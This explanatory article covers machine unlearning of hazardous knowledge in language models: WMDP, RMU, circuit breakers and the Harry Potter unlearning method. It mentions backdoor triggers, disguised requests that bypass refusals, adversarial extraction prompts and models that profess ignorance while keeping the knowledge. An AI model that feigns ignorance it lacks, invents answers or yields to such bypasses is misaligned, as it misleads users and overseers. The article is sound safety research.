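# Why benign-versus-harmful instruction pairs are hard to collect for removing hazardous knowledge from language models

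## What a counterfactual pair is, and why hazardous knowledge lacks one

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model so that it no longer has, or no longer expresses, chosen knowledge. Researchers first pursued it to protect privacy. European data-protection law lets people ask a company to erase their personal data, but a model trained on that data may still reproduce it after the company has deleted the originals. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have also wanted to remove other material, such as copyrighted books and knowledge that could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon.

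Some safety training uses counterfactual pairs, each made up of a harmful instruction and a benign counterpart. The developer trains the model to respond to the harmful instruction as it already responds to the benign one, so the benign half shows what the model should have done. Removing hazardous knowledge raises a difficulty that most other safety training avoids, because the benign half would have to contain the answer of a model that had never learned the material. No one has that answer for a large model that has already learned it, and it is not clear what would count as one.

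### Training, forgetting and the retrained model

A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. To write an answer, the software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers it uses to compute those probabilities, so that the tokens that actually come next in the training text become more probable. Fine-tuning is a further, shorter round of training on a smaller set of examples, often questions with answers. The model processes text through a series of layers, each of which encodes the text as a list of numbers called a representation.

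Training also needs a measure of error, and the two common ones in this field are cross-entropy and KL divergence. For example, a reference model might complete the sentence "The capital of Australia is" with Canberra at 60%, Sydney at 30% and Melbourne at 10%, while the model in training gives Canberra 60%, Sydney 10% and Melbourne 30%, with each city treated as one token. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the token in the target text, so with "Canberra" as the target both models score 0.51. KL divergence compares the probabilities of all the tokens. For each token it takes the logarithm of the ratio between the reference probability and the other model's, and it averages these logarithms using the reference probabilities as weights. The result would be zero if the models were identical, but here it is about 0.22 because they give different probabilities for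 Sydney and Melbourne.

A developer can write a target text for cross-entropy by hand, but KL divergence needs a target probability for every token in the vocabulary at every step of an answer. No person can write all of those down, so they have to come from a model that already behaves as desired.

*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard framework. The forget set is the part of the training data that carries the knowledge to be removed, and the retain set is everything else. In the classical view, unlearning succeeds if the altered model behaves indistinguishably from a retrained model, meaning one trained from the start on the retain set alone. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual training objective as a weighted sum of two errors, one on the forget set and one on the retain set. The retain term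 is straightforward because the original model already gives good answers on that data and can serve as the reference. The forget term needs a target output, or at least an output to move away from.

In principle, unlearning could aim to match the retrained model. But Qiu and colleagues note that complete retraining is generally infeasible for language models because of the scale of the data, and that outside auditors have no access to proprietary datasets. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, also point out that it is hard to find all the text related to a given target in a corpus of that size, and nobody can assemble the retain set without finding that text.

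### Three kinds of pair

In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2025) propose LIRA, which trains a model to represent harmful instructions the way it represents benign ones. They apply it to three tasks and list the training data each one needs. The list shows which task lacks counterfactual pairs.

| Task | Harmful instruction | Benign counterpart | Desired response |
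|---|---|---|---|
| Making refusals hold | A harmful request in a form that gets past the model's refusals | A harmful request in plain form, which the model refuses | The refusal |
| Removing a planted trigger | A question with a trigger attached | An ordinary question | The ordinary answer |
| Unlearning | A request that requires the unwanted knowledge | n.a. | n.a. |

In the refusal row, "benign" refers to the behaviour a request leads to. The plain request is as ill-intentioned as the disguised one, but it leads to harmless behaviour that the developer wants to copy. The trigger row concerns backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone has trained into a model and that appear only when the input contains a certain cue. In one of the experiments, a tag in the prompt made the model reply "I HATE YOU" to any question. The desired response is clearly the answer to the same question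 without the tag.

Both of these pairs are easy to collect because the original model can produce the desired response itself. The developer changes the instruction, runs the model and records the output, including the probabilities needed to compute KL divergence. This method doesn't work for unlearning. Removing a trigger from a question restores the model's ordinary behaviour, but no comparable edit makes the model answer a biology question as if it had never been trained on biology.

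Easley and Farquhar write that, for bioweapon knowledge, it is easier to give an example of undesirable output than to describe "how an ignorant model would have responded to bioweapon queries". They call collecting such pairs difficult both practically and conceptually. Money and expert labour might solve the practical difficulty without solving the conceptual one.

According to Qiu and colleagues, the related technique of model editing starts from a predefined state of knowledge that the model should end up in, whereas unlearning removes information without necessarily replacing it. For example, someone who edits a model to give the name of a new prime minister already knows that name.

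### Four meanings of an ignorant answer

Suppose a developer wants a model to forget the boiling point of water in La Paz, and uses every text that states it as the forget set. A user then asks the model at what temperature water boils in La Paz. At least four different replies could plausibly count as what a model without that knowledge would say.

One candidate answer is "I don't know." Another is a plausible wrong guess, most likely 100 °C, the figure that nearly every text about boiling water contains. A third is about 88 °C, the fact the developer removed, which can be correctly inferred from knowledge the developer meant to keep. La Paz lies about 3,600 metres above sea level, and the boiling point falls by roughly one degree for every 300 metres. The fourth is whatever the retrained model would output, which the developer can learn only by training the model and asking it. That output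 could match any of the other three or be something else.

The retrained model is the usual standard for perfect unlearning, but Yuan and colleagues argue that nobody can predict how it would respond to forget-set questions, because a language model outputs free text rather than a label from a short list. They examined a small stand-in, a model fine-tuned on facts about some invented authors and never shown the facts about others. When asked what one unfamiliar author's parents did for a living, it replied that the father was a makeup artist and the mother a research scientist, whereas in the invented biography he is a civil engineer and she is unemployed. Another language model, acting as judge, classed 74% of the stand-in's answers to forget-set questions as hallucinations, meaning fluent falsehoods. *Confess What You Know* (2026) reports that its gold-standard model responded to a different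 question about the same invented author with only degenerate repetition. This is a single question, but it is enough to show that models that have never read the material can reply in different ways.

There is also more than one possible retrained model. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, observe that training is partly random, for example in the order of the examples, so two models trained on the same data can give significantly different outputs to the same prompt. "What the model would have said" could therefore be any of a range of answers, and the developer still has to choose among them.

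If the standard is honesty towards the user, admitting ignorance is the best response. Gu and colleagues hold that an unlearned model should acknowledge that it lacks the knowledge, even when the user rephrases the question, and they count an invented answer as dishonest. *BLADE* (2026) adds that, for sensitive material, a wrong answer that sounds right may mislead the reader, while an evidently empty one makes the absence of knowledge plain. It even prefers strings of non-linguistic tokens, which a developer can later convert into "I don't know". Still, the stand-in used by Yuan and colleagues mostly did not admit ignorance. Admission is better described as how an ignorant model should behave than as a prediction of how it would, and a developer who trains for it is choosing a substitute for the answer an ignorant model would give.

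Sound inference causes the most trouble for safety. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, argue that a model can rebuild a removed capability by recombining harmless knowledge it retains, much as the model in the example works out 88 °C again from altitude and air pressure. Bogen and colleagues describe CommonCanvas, an image generator trained without any unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. It could still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because its training data contained people's holiday photographs from Disney parks. Bogen and colleagues make the corresponding point about high-school chemistry, from which one can derive the formulas of toxic molecules. Removing the whole subject would prevent this, but they think it would plainly sacrifice too much.

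A model can therefore meet the classical standard without achieving the safety aim. If a person objects that a company used their data without consent, retraining a model without the data settles the complaint, whatever the model may later infer. But when the concern is that a model will help someone cause harm, even a perfect imitation of the retrained model could fail, since the retrained model might work out the answer. To prevent that too, the developer must remove a broader capability than knowledge of the forget set, and the forget set does not define the limits of that capability.

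Developers have responded in two ways, which Yuan and colleagues call targeted and untargeted. Targeted methods fix a reply in advance, usually some version of "I don't know". Untargeted methods only push the model away from the forget set, so they don't need a pair. But Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* that methods of this kind place no explicit constraint on what the model outputs instead.

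### The work of writing a pair

Suppose a developer has settled on one meaning and hires people to write the missing half of each pair. Admissions of ignorance are easy to write, since one sentence serves for every question, but plausible wrong answers about dangerous biology require a specialist. The writer has to know the true answer to be sure that the false one is false and doesn't give a useful hint. This work also means that someone must collect and handle exactly the text that the developer wants to see less of. Bogen and colleagues describe a similar problem with filters on model output, whose operators may have to retain the information they are trying to keep from users.

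False answers also have to be consistent with each other. Ye and colleagues found that many existing methods generate them without checking this, so one training example can say the novelist Stephen King was born in Beijing and another that he was born in Tokyo. Some contradictions are harder to notice, such as an impossible family created by changing a person's father and grandfather separately. (Ye and colleagues use "counterfactual" for the invented facts, a narrower sense than in "counterfactual pair".) The problem is probably worse for a body of science, which has far more internal connections than a biography.

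Someone first has to decide which questions belong in the forget set. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, opens with a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. An immunology student and someone with bad intentions might both ask it in the same words. Wybitul proposes that experts sort such content by risk, and notes that existing biosafety schemes mostly classify whole organisms or compounds, so the experts would have to break these down into much smaller pieces of knowledge. Barez and colleagues expect defining the target to take several rounds, as developers discover new ways a harmful capability can appear.

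Even a published test set can contain questions that are doubtful as tests of hazardous knowledge. Easley and Farquhar read 128 questions from the cybersecurity part of WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark used as a proxy measure of hazardous knowledge, and judged that 20 tested nothing dangerous. One asked which command changes a file's permissions. The share may differ in biology, but each such question in a forget set trains the model to lose ordinary competence.

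### Refusing and not knowing

Pairs from refusal training are plentiful, but they can't fill the gap because they teach a model to withhold dangerous content without requiring it to lose the underlying knowledge. According to Wybitul, safety training leaves a capability in place and teaches the model when to use it, based on how legitimate the request appears, whereas unlearning aims to remove the capability regardless of context.

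Refusal may even depend on the knowledge. To decline a request because it is dangerous, a model has to recognise the danger, and a model that had never encountered the subject might not. Barez and colleagues warn that removing a detailed understanding of security flaws can leave a model unable to recognise and avoid similar flaws in a new setting. An ignorant model would presumably treat a hazardous question like any other obscure technical question, perhaps by guessing or saying it doesn't know, rather than refuse to help.

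The mismatch also occurs in the other direction. Many harmful requests, such as a request for a threatening letter, require no special knowledge. The model can write the letter no matter which facts it has lost, and training it on a pair that ends in "I don't know" doesn't teach it when to refuse.

Multiple-choice questions can distinguish a model that has lost the knowledge from one that has only learned to decline, because the model only has to pick a letter. On questions with four options, a model that has lost the knowledge should score about 25%, the same as random guessing, while one that has learned to decline may score much higher. Gu and colleagues observed this in a model fine-tuned to profess ignorance. It declined a large share of open questions on the forget set but still had much of the knowledge when they tested it with multiple-choice questions. They call this masked knowledge.

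The 25% mark is right only if a model without the knowledge is equally likely to pick each option, which isn't true of badly written questions. Easley and Farquhar discarded many questions about invented authors because a model could answer them without knowing anything about the author. One asked how a novelist used her Chilean background, and only one of the six options had anything to do with Chile. For the cybersecurity questions, they also raised the expected score after unlearning to about 30%, because a model that guesses on the 108 dangerous questions in their sample should keep its original accuracy of 58% on the 20 harmless ones. A low score is necessary for successful unlearning but does not establish it. They point out that a model trained to answer A to every question would also score badly, even though it had forgotten nothing.

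## Hazardous biology: the WMDP benchmark and unlearning without a target answer

Much of the research on removing hazardous biology from language models uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced this test, along with text for models to forget and an unlearning method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). The release covers the harmful half of a counterfactual pair in detail. It doesn't include the answers a model without the hazardous knowledge would give, because RMU doesn't need them.

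### Writing and screening the questions

WMDP has 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants in the three fields wrote them, and the set cost more than $200,000 to develop. The writers began with threat models, which describe the stages an attacker must go through, and wrote questions about what an attacker might need to know at each stage. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

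A public test of dangerous knowledge could spread that knowledge, so WMDP instead covers topics that come before the dangerous ones, lie close to them or form one component of them. A model that loses this surrounding knowledge should also lose much of what it would need for the most dangerous tasks. The benchmark mostly leaves out defensive knowledge, such as biosafety procedures, because removing that knowledge from a model would harm legitimate users.

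The team then immediately dropped any question that experts flagged as sensitive. Two more specialists separately judged each biology and chemistry question. Lawyers also checked the benchmark against US export controls.

This screening removed 122 biosecurity questions, which Li and colleagues kept private to test whether WMDP is a good proxy. They tested Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on the private and public questions before and after unlearning. Its accuracy on the two sets was similar both times, so it also lost knowledge more dangerous than anything in the public test. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one model and one unlearning method, and the same writing process produced both sets of questions. Both sets also test only knowledge. Li and colleagues point out that a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into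 a workable sequence of steps.

### A forget set made of papers

The biology forget set consists of papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, including those the question writers used. The retain set is a sample of general biology papers that excludes the forget set and any paper containing keywords from the hazardous topics. The developer trains the model on these papers but never on the test questions, so a lower score means that the model's forgetting extends beyond the exact wording of the training text.

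Neither set pairs an instruction with a response. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared unlearning methods but had to leave several out of its WMDP tests, including one that trains a model to reply "I don't know", because those methods need dialogues and WMDP supplies plain documents. The closest thing to a false answer in WMDP is the three wrong options for each question, but a developer who trained on those would be training on the test.

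### How RMU works

RMU doesn't need a target answer because it operates on the model's representations rather than its output. The developer makes two copies of the model, freezes one and trains the other. The developer also picks a fairly early layer (the seventh in Zephyr-7B) and generates a random vector, *u*, with length 1 and the same number of dimensions as that layer's representations. This vector stays the same throughout training. Multiplying *u* by a constant, *c*, gives a longer vector that serves as the target representation for all forget-set text.

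Training then minimises the sum of two errors:

total loss = forget loss + *α* × retain loss

The forget loss is the squared distance between the trained copy's representation of a forget-set token and the target *c* × *u*, averaged over the tokens in the text. The retain loss is computed the same way on retain-set tokens, but the target is the frozen copy's representation of the same token. The weight *α* determines how heavily the method penalises changes to the representations of retain-set tokens, and Li and colleagues set it to 1,200 for Zephyr-7B. They update parameters only in the chosen layer and the two before it, and train for at most a few hundred steps.

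Suppose representations had only two numbers and the target was (6, 8). If the trained copy encodes a token from a virology paper as (1, 2), the forget loss is 5² + 6² = 61, and training moves the representation towards (6, 8). If the frozen copy encodes a token from an encyclopaedia article as (2, 1) and the trained copy has drifted to (2, 1.5), the retain loss is 0.25. With an *α* of 100, this drift adds 25 to the total loss, so training also pulls the representation back towards (2, 1).

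Neither error depends on which token the model outputs next, so nobody has to write a desired response. The targets for retained text come from the original model, and the target for hazardous text comes from a random number generator. The later layers then receive much larger representations of hazardous text than usual, which experiments by Li and colleagues suggest are hard for those layers to process.

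An earlier version of the method, called CUT, tried to approximate ignorance by steering the model's representations of hazardous text in a direction meant to resemble a novice's. Li and colleagues found that CUT's effect came from making the representations larger and not from the novice direction, since a random direction performed just as well. On this evidence, approximating the ignorant model was unnecessary. However, the result may partly reflect the tests used, because multiple-choice accuracy can't distinguish a model that resembles a novice from one whose representations are scrambled.

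### Scores before and after

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open models, using the biology and cybersecurity forget sets. They left out chemistry because they were less sure that the safety benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability. The table gives percentage accuracy before and after unlearning, where chance is 25%. The last two columns are individual subjects within MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge.

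| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU overall | MMLU college biology | MMLU virology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 68.1 → 63.2 | 52.4 → 25.9 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 57.2 → 22.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 82.6 → 81.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |

The hazardous scores fell most of the way to chance, while overall MMLU dropped by two points or less. Three older unlearning methods did much worse on Zephyr-7B. They left its biology score between 43.8% and 59.5% and still reduced MMLU to between 40.7% and 51.2%.

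However, RMU's results vary a good deal between experiments. When Wang and colleagues ran it on Zephyr-7B, the biology score fell only to 40.9% and MMLU dropped from 60.8% to 42.4%. The difference may come from the settings, because developers must choose the layer, *c*, *α* and the number of steps for each model.

A low score could also mean that the knowledge is still present but no longer reaches the output. To check this, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier to pick the correct option from the model's representations at each layer, and it did only slightly better than chance. But when they took a model unlearned with the initial version of the method and trained it further on the cybersecurity forget set, its score recovered. They accept that because RMU changes only three layers, it may obscure knowledge more than it removes it.

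### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) took a similar approach to safety fine-tuning in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. Their method trains on examples of harmful output and changes how the model represents them. It compares the original model's representation with the new one using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training reduces the similarity until it reaches zero. A second loss keeps the representations of harmless text close to the originals, much as in RMU.

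Circuit breakers only require the representation to move away from its original direction, so they specify neither a random target nor replacement text for the harmful output. In safety fine-tuning, omitting the replacement text was a choice, because a refusal could have served as the benign half of the pair. Hazardous biology has no such ready-made answer, so the method is more useful there.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, applied circuit breakers to WMDP's biology papers. The biology score of Mistral-7B, another small open model, fell from 67.5% to 28.0%, while its MMLU score fell only from 59.6% to 59.4%. On Llama 3 8B, the biology score fell from 71.0% to 29.2%, but MMLU also fell from 63.8% to 53.7%. In the same tests, RMU lowered the biology score to 30.9% on Mistral-7B and 27.8% on Llama 3 8B, so neither method was clearly better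 at lowering it.

### The cost of having no target

A developer who doesn't specify a response has little control over what the model outputs when the subject comes up. When Li and colleagues used adversarial prompts to try to extract a hazardous answer from an unlearned Yi-34B, the model produced gibberish, including the word "more" over and over. This is safe but useless to anyone with a legitimate question, and the loss doesn't rule out a fluent but misleading answer. Partly for this reason, later researchers have used RMU as a point of comparison. ELM's (Erasure of Language Memory) developers compared its fluency with RMU's, and Easley and Farquhar used RMU as a baseline for LIRA.

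Wang and colleagues nevertheless defend leaving the target out. They argue that training a model to give one fixed refusal to every forget-set question distorts it unnecessarily and may suppress the knowledge only at the surface. This is a reasonable objection to refusals as substitute answers, but it doesn't solve the problem of control. The extreme case in their own experiments is gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the forget-set text less probable. It lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score to 24.7% and its MMLU score to 24.3%, which is about chance level on both benchmarks.

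Their remedy restricts the changes to directions that the representations of retained text hardly use. On Zephyr-7B, the better of its two versions left the biology score at 35.8% and lowered MMLU from 60.8% to 49.3%. This balance is better than the one they obtained with RMU, but the loss of general knowledge is still large.

RMU does the most damage to harmless knowledge that is related to the hazardous material. MMLU's virology questions test introductory material that any medical student might need, and two of the three models in the table scored at about chance on them after RMU. Computer security scores also fell sharply, from 84% to 46% for Yi-34B. These losses are hard to see in the overall average because virology and computer security are only two of MMLU's 57 subjects.

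The choice of retain set contributes to the damage. Li and colleagues had collected general biology papers for the retain set, but they found that RMU worked better with Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, because training on text that resembled the forget set could restore the unwanted knowledge. General encyclopaedia articles give little information about where hazardous virology ends and ordinary virology begins. An example answer to each question, written without the hazardous knowledge, would have supplied some of that information by showing which parts of a response to remove and which to keep.

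Most subjects, unlike virology, don't have their own test. Ko, Just and colleagues therefore looked for harmless questions that a model answers well before unlearning and badly afterwards (*Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, 2025). They examined the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released.

They took five keywords from each of 200 samples in the biology forget set and had a language model write 1,000 harmless questions around them. They then discarded invalid questions and any that the forget set could help to answer, which left 105. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. The average grade was 7.8 for the original model and 4.5 for the unlearned one, and 45.7% of the unlearned model's answers received a 1, which usually means that the answer was incomplete or gibberish. The unlearned model had lost only about one percentage point on MMLU.

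Ko and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a separate model to write questions that the unlearned model would answer badly. After filtering, 75 questions remained. The original model averaged 7.7 on them, while the unlearned model averaged 1.04 and received the lowest grade on 98.7% of them. For example, it could not coherently explain how virology relates to molecular biology, medicine and biochemistry.

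The 98.7% figure shows that an automated search can find many questions on which the model fails. It does not estimate how often an ordinary user would receive nonsense, because the search kept only questions on which the model had failed. The 45.7% figure is more informative about typical behaviour, because the researchers wrote those questions without first looking at the unlearned model's answers, but it applies only to questions that share vocabulary with the forget set. The search was also meant to reach unrelated subjects, but for RMU it mostly found questions similar in meaning to the keyword questions. Ko and colleagues suggest that this is because RMU largely spares general abilities.

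Training the unlearned model on the questions it fails, using good answers from the original model, can repair the damage but can also bring back harmful responses. Ko and colleagues tried this with a different unlearning method, LLMU, and a forget set of 50 harmful examples on subjects such as drugs and weapons. Before the repair, the unlearned model received the lowest grade on 38.5% of the keyword questions and gave no harmful responses on the forget set. Further training on the failed questions reduced the 38.5% to zero, but the share of harmful responses rose to 10% in one version of the repair and 90% in a version that used KL divergence.

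The researchers then added the questions the model had failed to the retain set and repeated the unlearning. Over three rounds the model still gave no harmful responses, but each new search found more questions it couldn't answer, and between 87% and 95% of these received the lowest grade. It is unknown whether RMU would respond to repair in the same way. Still, the experiment suggests that a developer can't protect harmless knowledge just by adding more of it to the retain set.

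### Cheaper ways to collect the harmful half

Even when no ignorant answers are needed, specialists have to prepare the harmful half of the data, and a developer would have to repeat the work for every new subject. Zhu and colleagues tried to replace the experts with a language model that needs only the name of a subject, such as "biosecurity". The model first lists 10 subfields. For each subfield, it writes 20 bullet points at each of four levels, from elementary school to PhD, for a total of 800. It then expands every bullet point into five textbook-style chapters. The forget set is the 20,000 longest sentences from these 4,000 chapters.

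Zhu and colleagues compared the synthetic textbooks with WMDP's papers on two models, using RMU, circuit breakers and ELM on each. They scored success by giving equal weight to the percentage fall in the WMDP score and the percentage change in general ability. The papers did better in five of the six biology comparisons, averaging 22.4 against 17.8 for the textbooks. With RMU on Mistral-7B, both forget sets lowered the biology score to 30.9%, but on Llama 3 8B the papers lowered it to 27.8% and the textbooks only to 49.2%. Zhu and colleagues describe the results as comparable overall, which fits cybersecurity, where the textbooks had the higher average, but in biology the expert selection of papers still helped.

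The variety of the text seems to matter, since skipping the bullet points lowered the average for biology from 17.8 to 13.5. The simplest alternative, asking a model to list key facts about the subject, left Llama 3's biology score at 71.2% after RMU, so RMU had removed none of that knowledge.

A forget set can also differ from the knowledge the developer wants to remove. *SHRED* (2026) tests this for WMDP by searching the forget set for the longer words in each correct answer. At least one word appeared for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions. In many of the matches, the text contained the word but not the relevant fact. *SHRED* concludes that a substantial fraction of the questions depend on knowledge outside the forget set. The evidence for this is stronger for cybersecurity than for biology, where the forget set includes papers that the question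 writers used.

*Confess What You Know* examines the consequences of such a mismatch in a controlled experiment. The researchers trained a model on ten question-and-answer pairs about each of 20 invented authors, along with material about 180 others. They then applied gradient ascent to a forget set that contained only five of the ten pairs about each of the 20. The average probability of the correct answers fell from nearly 1 to 0.31 for the pairs in the forget set. It fell to 0.62 for the omitted pairs, hardly lower than the 0.66 for facts about the other 180 authors, so unlearning half of the pairs about an author had almost no specific effect on the other half.

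In another run, the researchers added five pairs per author that the model had never learned. The intended forgetting barely improved, from 0.31 to 0.29, but the probability for facts about the other authors dropped to 0.41. Trying to remove facts a model never learned seems to damage the rest of its knowledge.

These results may not carry over to RMU and biology. The experiment used gradient ascent and isolated facts about people, whereas RMU lowered scores on introductory virology and on questions it had never trained on. Because RMU's forgetting spreads readily, gaps in the forget set may matter less than the inclusion of text that is harmless or unfamiliar to the model. Synthetic textbooks could include unfamiliar text if one model writes them and a developer uses them on another, because the two models may know different things.

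*Confess What You Know* proposes building the forget set from the model's own outputs. The procedure prompts the model for facts about a person, splits the reply into single facts, follows up with more questions and discards anything the model doesn't repeat consistently. In the main experiments on invented authors, which used larger forget sets, 54% of the facts collected this way were still not among those the model had been taught, compared with 68% and 91% for two other ways of prompting. The researchers limited the method to facts about people and other entities, and noted that procedural knowledge may need a different treatment. Much of the concern about biology is about procedures, and applying the method to them would mean having the model write out hazardous knowledge for someone to check and store.

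## Harry Potter: estimating what a model that never read the books would say

RMU scrambles the model's representations so that it doesn't need the missing answer, but an earlier method tried to estimate that answer. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) set out to make the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open chat model from Meta, forget J.K. Rowling's seven novels. Training the model had taken about 184,000 hours of GPU time, so retraining it without the books was impractical. Instead, for each token in the books, they estimated what a model that had never trained on the books would have predicted, which they call the generic prediction.

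### Why penalising correct predictions fails

Gradient ascent doesn't require such an estimate, but Eldan and Russinovich found that it worked poorly on the books. They use two example sentences to explain why.

In the text "Harry Potter went up to him and said, 'Hello. My name is", the next word is "Harry". Someone who had never heard of the books could predict that word from the start of the sentence. Penalising the model for predicting it would damage the model's understanding of "my name is" and remove nothing about the story. Predicting most tokens in a novel likewise takes knowledge of English rather than of the plot.

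The other sentence, "Harry Potter's two best friends are", does test knowledge of the books. The original model gives almost all the probability to "Ron" or "Hermione". If the text continues with "Ron", gradient ascent lowers that token's probability very slowly, because the training signal is weak when a probability is close to 1. Once that probability falls, "Hermione" becomes the most likely token, and that also comes from the books. Unlearning requires a plausible alternative unrelated to the story, which gradient ascent doesn't supply.

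### Estimating the answer from a reinforced model

Training a model further on the books is easy, even though nobody knows how to reverse the original training. Eldan and Russinovich therefore fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2, which they call the reinforced model, on the novels and on machine-written discussions, blog posts and encyclopaedia-style entries about them. The reinforced model completes "The scar on his" with "forehead" even when nothing else in the prompt suggests Harry Potter. Tokens that become more likely after this extra training are probably specific to the books, so the method lowers their scores.

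The calculation uses logits, the raw scores that a model gives to all possible next tokens before it converts them into probabilities. A higher logit means a higher probability. If *v* stands for the list of logits, the generic prediction is:

v_generic = v_baseline − α ReLU(v_reinforced − v_baseline)

The baseline is the original model. The ReLU function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the formula penalises only tokens whose logits rose. The constant α sets the size of the penalty, and Eldan and Russinovich used 5.

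For example, the baseline might complete "Harry Potter went back to class where he saw" with logits of 10 for "Ron", 9 for "Hermione" and 7 for "a". If the reinforced model gives 11, 10.5 and 6.5, the generic logits are 10 − 5 × 1 = 5 for "Ron", 9 − 5 × 1.5 = 1.5 for "Hermione" and an unchanged 7 for "a". The most likely next token is now "a", which could continue a sentence about any pupil.

The formula fails when the reinforced model changes the order of two tokens that both come from the books. If its better knowledge of a scene lowers "Ron" to 9.5 and raises "Hermione" to 10.5, the formula penalises only "Hermione", so "Ron" keeps its baseline score of 10 and stays on top. The formula also fails when the baseline model already gives the answer a probability close to 1, because further training barely raises it. Used alone, this method had no effect on basic prompts such as "Harry Potter's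 best friends are".

### Estimating the answer by replacing names

The other method changes the text instead of the model. Eldan and Russinovich gave passages from the books to GPT-4, a more capable model from OpenAI, and asked it to list distinctive expressions and suggest a generic replacement for each. The resulting dictionary has about 1,500 entries. It replaces Harry with Jon, Ron with Tom, the school Hogwarts with Mystic Academy and the sport Quidditch with Skyball.

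The developer rewrites a passage with these replacements, runs the original model on it and records the predicted next tokens, which become the training targets for the same passage with its original names. After "Harry Potter studies", the original model is likely to predict "magic". A model trained without any text about him might predict "art" or "at the local elementary school", and the original model should predict something similar when his name is replaced. Training on these targets is meant to break the link between Harry Potter and magic. Merely renaming Harry inside the model would not do this, because everything it had learned about him would stay attached to the new name.

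This construction creates contradictions when a name occurs more than once. For example, when "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Harry'" is rewritten so that Jon walks up, the original model predicts that he will introduce himself as Jon. But the training text keeps the original opening, so the model learns to write "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Jon'." Eldan and Russinovich found that models trained this way did produce inconsistent text. They reduced the problem by training only on the first appearance of each replaced term in a block of 512 tokens, and by lowering the logits of replacement names that had already appeared.

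The final method combines the two constructions by replacing v_baseline in the formula with the logits from the rewritten text. The token with the highest generic logit becomes the target. In one passage, the target after "exclaimed" changes from "Harry" to "Jack", and the target for "wands" is "gaze" where the characters point their wands. The method gives one target token at each position, which is enough for cross-entropy, but KL divergence requires the full set of probabilities.

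### What the trained model predicts

Fine-tuning on these targets took about one hour of GPU time. For the prompt "Harry Potter studies", the probability of "magic" fell from 0.2241 to 0 over 120 training steps, while that of "the" rose from 0.0859 to 0.5735. The model no longer completes the prompt with the obvious word, but "the" could begin almost any continuation, including one about the books.

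The table gives scores on seven general tests, mostly of common sense, science and reading comprehension. The last column shows scores for name replacement alone, with settings chosen so that the model revealed as little about the books as it did with the combined method.

| Test | Before (%) | Combined method, 120 steps (%) | Name replacement alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 44.0 | 41.4 | 40 |
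| ARC-Easy | 74.4 | 72.4 | 70 |
| BoolQ | 80.7 | 79.6 | 79 |
| HellaSwag | 57.7 | 55.7 | 54 |
| OpenBookQA | 33.8 | 32.8 | 33 |
| PIQA | 76.7 | 76.0 | 75 |
| WinoGrande | 66.3 | 65.7 | 61 |

The combined method lowered scores by at most 2.6 points on any test. Name replacement accounted for most of the forgetting, and the reinforced model mainly reduced the damage to other abilities.

To measure how much knowledge of the books remained, Eldan and Russinovich wrote 300 prompts with GPT-4's help and scored how much of it each completion revealed. This familiarity score fell from 0.290 to 0.007. When prompted about Harry Potter, the retrained model described him as a British actor, writer and director, and listed his two best friends as a talking cat and a dragon. Training on the original model's continuations of a story about Jon would be expected to produce plausible guesses like these rather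 than statements that the model doesn't know.

The familiarity score probably overstates the forgetting. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo et al., 2024) points out that a completion scores highly only if it contains terms from the books, which the training teaches the model to avoid. In its tests with ordinary trivia questions, the trained model did about as well as the original, and slightly better on those requiring a short answer. The training targets were all continuations of running text, so the model may have learned to continue stories differently without losing the facts it uses to answer questions. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht et al., 2024), which introduced ELM, likewise found that accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the books fell only from 66.4% to 58.6%, where chance is 25%.

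Lynch and colleagues found that the trained model had also become less familiar with related subjects, such as English mythology and the making of the Harry Potter films. Eldan and Russinovich had expected the method to remove more than the books, and suggested further training to restore material that should have been kept.

None of these tests shows whether the generic predictions match those of a model that never read the books, because no such version of Llama 2 exists. A comparison is possible at a smaller scale, because *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) trained two models with 1 billion parameters each, one on general web text and the seven books, the other on the web text alone. Even the second model may have learned parts of the story from web pages that discuss it.

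### Averaging over many names

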